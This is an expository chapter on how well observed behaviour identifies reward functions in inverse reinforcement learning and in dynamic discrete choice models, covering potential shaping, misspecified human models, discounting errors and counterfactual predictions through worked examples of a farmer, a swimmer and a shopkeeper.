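### Moving reward from one step to another

A farmer can sell her grain at harvest for $100 or store it and sell it for $120 a year later. Her discount factor is 0.9, so storing is worth 0.9 · $120 = $108 to her, and she stores it. She might instead get 90 units of reward from having a full barn and only 20 from the later sale. Storing is then worth 90 + 0.9 · 20, which is also 108.

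This is an example of potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, the full barn has a potential of 100 and every other state has a potential of zero. Along any sequence of states, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the agent's starting state. Potential shaping therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities, as Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999.

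The cancellation requires the right discount factor. The table gives the value of storing the grain under three reward functions that differ only by potential shaping at a factor of 0.9. Selling at harvest is always worth 100.

| Reward for a full barn | Reward for the later sale | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.90, with a 20% chance of losing the grain in a fire | γ = 0.89 | γ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
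| 0 | 120 | 108 | 86.4 | 106.8 | 96 |
| 90 | 20 | 108 | 86.4 | 107.8 | 106 |
| −900 | 1,120 | 108 | 86.4 | 96.8 | −4 |

The risk of fire changes the transition probabilities, but all three functions still make the same prediction. If she becomes less patient and her discount factor falls to 0.8, the first function predicts that she will sell at harvest and the second predicts that she will store. Under the third function, she hates a full barn but loves the sale that follows, and its prediction changes even if her discount factor falls only to 0.89.

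### Rewards that cancel at particular odds

Other changes to the reward leave behaviour the same only under the transition probabilities the analyst has observed. Suppose a woman goes swimming in a lake every Saturday. The water is warm half the time, but she can't tell until she gets in. Staying at home is worth 1 to her. Going to the lake is worth 2 on average if a warm swim is worth 4 and a cold one 0, or if a cold swim is worth 4 and a warm one 0. Her visits can't show which she prefers, but in a heatwave, when the water is always warm, the first utility function predicts that she will go and the second predicts that she will stay at home.

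Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average. Small changes in the odds can matter if the rewards are extreme. If a warm swim is worth 102 and a cold one −98, the average is still 2 when half the Saturdays are warm. If only 49% are warm, the average falls to zero, and she should stay at home.

These two ambiguities are the only ones left if the analyst correctly assumes a softmax rule and knows the discount factor and transition probabilities. They do no harm while the discount factor and transition probabilities stay the same, because every reward function that fits ranks all possible policies in the same order. But Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some pair of reward functions that fitted the old behaviour perfectly will rank policies in opposite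 ways. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless actions never affect what happens next.

### Which mistakes about the person are tolerable

So far the analyst has had the right model of how the person chooses. Skalse and Abate also ask what happens when that model is wrong. Suppose a person's true reward function is R\*, and her actual way of choosing, g, turns it into a policy. The analyst assumes a different way of choosing, f, and infers a reward function R_H that would lead to the same policy:

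f(R_H) = g(R\*).

They call f robust to this mistake, within a margin ε, if it meets four conditions:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Any policy that g can produce, f can produce too, so the analyst never sees behaviour that the model rules out.
3. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is also at most ε, so the inference would work if f were correct.
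4. f and g are different.

To measure the distance in this definition, Skalse and Abate remove any differences between the two reward functions due to potential shaping or S′-redistribution, scale both functions to the same length, and then measure how far apart they are. Without the scaling, multiplying a reward function by 10 would take it far from the original even though the same behaviour would still be best, while a tiny reward function and its negative would be close together even though they rank policies in opposite ways. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. A small distance guarantees that someone who optimises one function will do nearly as well as possible by the other, relative to the range between the best and worst policies.

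They apply the framework to the three models that researchers use most. The first assumes that people behave optimally, and the second that they choose actions by applying the softmax rule to each action's long-run value. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people give up some reward to keep their behaviour random, so they avoid plans that depend on getting every step right, such as a slightly faster train journey with several connections.

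| Assumed model | Mistakes that still give the right ranking of policies | Mistakes that still give the right optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |
| Softmax | The wrong β | Any real way of choosing in which every action has some chance and the best ones are the most likely |
| Maximum causal entropy | The wrong weight on randomness | No simple description |

A wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, as it does for single choices. An analyst using the softmax model can also make much bigger mistakes about how a person chooses and still infer what is best for her in her present situation. Suppose a driver takes the best of three routes on 80% of days and each of the others on 10%, regardless of how bad each one is. The analyst will correctly infer which route is best, but will conclude that the other two are equally good. If the best route closes, the analyst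 won't know which of the other two to recommend.

If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, Skalse and Abate can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they regard as very large, for any of the three models. The result covers any model in which potential shaping and S′-redistribution leave behaviour unchanged, so a more realistic model of human mistakes may have the same problem. This matters in practice because estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

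*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a similar result about small errors in the observed behaviour. If the model is continuous, so that small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, two people can behave almost identically yet have opposite reward functions. For example, under a softmax rule, someone who barely prefers tea and someone who barely prefers coffee will order the two drinks in nearly the same proportions. Ruling out small reward functions doesn't solve this, because a large one may consist almost entirely of potential shaping and still express only a faint preference.

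This last result can overstate the harm, because the distance measure scales up faint preferences. Serving coffee to someone who barely prefers tea does her little harm, but the measure counts it as the largest possible mistake.

The results about discounting and transition probabilities are more serious, but they describe the worst case. In the lake example, a one-point change in the odds altered the decision only because the rewards were 102 and −98. If the analyst knew that all rewards were between −10 and 10, the same change could alter the value of a swim by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the analyst would have to be sure that the restriction didn't exclude the true reward function.

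### Mistaken beliefs and long-term plans

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe how ordinary behaviour can lead an analyst to infer the wrong goal. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an analyst who assumes she knew it was closed would naturally conclude that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pills, or want the side effects. If someone keeps forgetting her passwords, a program that infers goals from her keystrokes might infer that she likes resetting them.

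These mistakes affect what a helper would do next. If the first person wanted coffee, the helper should tell her about another café that is open. A helper who thinks she wanted a walk would have no reason to mention it.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. One analysis assumed that she acted optimally, apart from softmax noise. After she had put the task off for six days, it gave a very high probability that she didn't care about finishing. When she did the work on the last day, the estimate returned roughly to its starting value, because the analysis now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second analysis allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. It never gave a high probability that she didn't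 care.

She might wait because of how she discounts the future. Suppose she multiplies the utility of anything n days away by 1/(1 + n). Doing the work has a utility of −1, and finishing brings a reward with a utility of 2.5 the next day. Today, she values working now at 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at 2.5/3 − 1/2 = 0.33, so she puts it off, expecting to work tomorrow. She makes the same comparison each day until the last, when she can no longer put it off and works because 0.25 is more than the 0 she would get from not working. An analyst who ignores her discounting would infer from the first few days that finishing is worth less to her than the effort, when it is worth two and a half times as much.

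Long plans are a particular problem for an analyst who scores models by how well they predict. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her actions correctly. A model that includes her goal could predict all of them, but it would score worse than the false model if it made a few small errors about how she pursues the goal. If someone cancelled the goal on day 50, the false model would wrongly predict that she would carry on.

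They suggest giving more weight to the predictions that depend most on the person's goals. Here, that means day 100, or any day when the task no longer serves the goal. The analyst also needs records that cover the whole plan. Internet companies have plenty of data on students reading course notes, but much less on the same students taking the exam and getting a job.

### When small errors stay small

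*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how much it matters to assume the wrong kind of irrationality. In simulations, the harm from treating every person as noisily rational was much greater than the effect of the irrationalities themselves when the analyst knew about them. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because she doesn't see a better one further away. An analyst who assumes she saw both concludes that the nearby one can't be much worse.

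People's real biases are never known exactly, so an analyst needs to know whether a nearly correct model is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. They describe the reward with a set of parameters θ and measure the error in the analyst's model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the true model and the analyst's model give to the person's actions. If the divergence is 0.01, the true model's log-likelihood would be 5 higher than the analyst's after about 500 actions.

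The pessimistic answer applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions and any divergence above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour is that close to the analyst's model but whose reward parameters are so far from the inferred ones that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs someone whose behaviour is peculiar at exactly the actions the analyst recorded. Hong and colleagues think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice.

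Their optimistic answer is a bound on the average error:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · divergence.

It assumes that the behaviour of both the person and the model is strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The constant c measures how sharply the probabilities of actions respond to the parameters. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most about 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error but reduces the limit on the error itself by only about 29%.

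Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. The limit is

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · (error in the factor) / ((1 − γ₁) · (1 − γ₂)),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true factors. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and factors of 0.50 and 0.49, this is about 0.3. With factors of 0.90 and 0.89 it is about 7, and with 0.99 and 0.98 it is 400. So the guarantee is useful for short-sighted people but says almost nothing about those who plan far ahead. A similar formula for mistaken beliefs about transition probabilities has (1 − γ)² in the denominator and weakens in the same way.

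The errors in their experiments were much milder. In one set, a simulated person on a grid could stop at a nearby point worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to reach a goal worth more. Her moves went astray 30% of the time, but she underestimated this risk. The reward error grew at most in proportion to the divergence. Results for simulated short-sighted people were similar.

Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An analyst who assumed they were skilled pilots could easily infer the wrong location for the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then changed the analyst's model of their play step by step from near-optimal towards the imitation. The inferred location became steadily more accurate.

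This is encouraging, but the analyst had only one number to find in each experiment, such as the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate object that the theory assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They add that reward functions with similar parameters can make very different behaviour optimal, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem where it fails, and warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

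The two sets of results are compatible because they allow the analyst different amounts of freedom. Suppose the farmer is indifferent between selling for $100 now and $120 next year, and the analyst assumes that she cares only about money and the nuisance of storage, which is as bad for her as losing $k now. With a discount factor of 0.9, k is 0.9 · 120 − 100 = 8. If the analyst wrongly assumes 0.89, k comes out as 6.8. The error is modest because this model excludes the strange rewards in the earlier table, but it also excludes the possibility that the farmer enjoys having a full barn.

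An analyst might prefer to learn the person's biases instead of assuming them. Jarrett and colleagues, for example, can infer mistaken beliefs about how actions lead to outcomes, but they still have to specify other parts of the model first, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give.

### Which policy predictions survive

Economists found the same ambiguity when they studied decisions over time. In 1987 John Rust modelled how the maintenance manager of a bus company decided when to replace engines. Others have used models of this kind, called dynamic discrete choice models, to study careers, education and how many children people have. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) extends the theory of what is identifiable to people who make discrete and continuous choices at once, such as whether to take a job and how much to save.

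Rust showed in 1994 that choices don't identify the payoffs in these models, even if the analyst knows the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the distribution of the random shocks that affect each decision. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that choices reveal only the differences between the options' long-run values in each state. If the analyst also knows the payoff of one option in every state, the choices determine all the other payoffs. Researchers often set that known payoff to zero, for instance by assuming that a firm gets nothing when it closes.

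Suppose a shopkeeper decides every January whether to trade for another year or close for good. Her discount factor is 0.9, and her choices show that trading for one more year before closing is worth $5,000 more to her than closing at once. One possible explanation is that she makes $5,000 a year and gets nothing when she closes. Another is that she makes $15,000 a year and can sell the premises for $100,000 when she closes. Waiting a year to sell reduces the present value of the sale by a tenth, or $10,000, which again leaves a gain of $5,000. The table shows what each explanation predicts after various changes.

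| Change | Profit of $5,000, premises worth nothing | Profit of $15,000, premises worth $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays open | Stays open |
| Annual fee of $7,000 for trading | Closes | Closes |
| Grant of $60,000 for closing | Closes | Closes |
| Tax of 50% on profits | Stays open | Closes |
| Yearly 10% risk of a flood that destroys the premises | Stays open | Closes |
| Discount factor falls to 0.8 | Stays open | Closes |

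In 2021, Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues gave general conditions under which every payoff function that fits the behaviour gives the same prediction. These conditions hold when a change adds a known amount to a payoff, as the fee and the grant do. They generally don't hold for a percentage change in payoffs or a change in the transition probabilities, unless the analyst knows more about the payoffs.

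The two accounts of the shopkeeper predict different choices when the odds of a flood change, even though the three accounts of the farmer still agreed when there was a risk of fire. The farmer's extra reward depended on what happened next, because it came only if the grain survived. Economists usually define a payoff by the state and the action alone. The shopkeeper's $15,000 is a payoff of this kind. It is the same whether or not there is a flood, so the two accounts match only under the old odds.

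Even a safe prediction can depend on the distribution the analyst assumes for the random shocks. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that this assumption matters both when the analyst estimates the payoffs and when the analyst predicts behaviour under the new policy. An error in it could therefore change the predicted number of shops that close under the $7,000 fee, even though both accounts of the shopkeeper agree.

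When a prediction isn't safe, the analyst can still work out what it depends on. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) treats predicting what competing firms will do as a separate step, taken after the analyst has established what can be learned from the data about the model's parameters. In every account that fits the shopkeeper's behaviour, her profit is $5,000 plus a tenth of what the premises are worth. With a 50% tax, she will close if the premises are worth more than $50,000 and stay open if they are worth less. The analyst can therefore predict what she will do from a rough valuation of the building, without knowing her whole payoff function.
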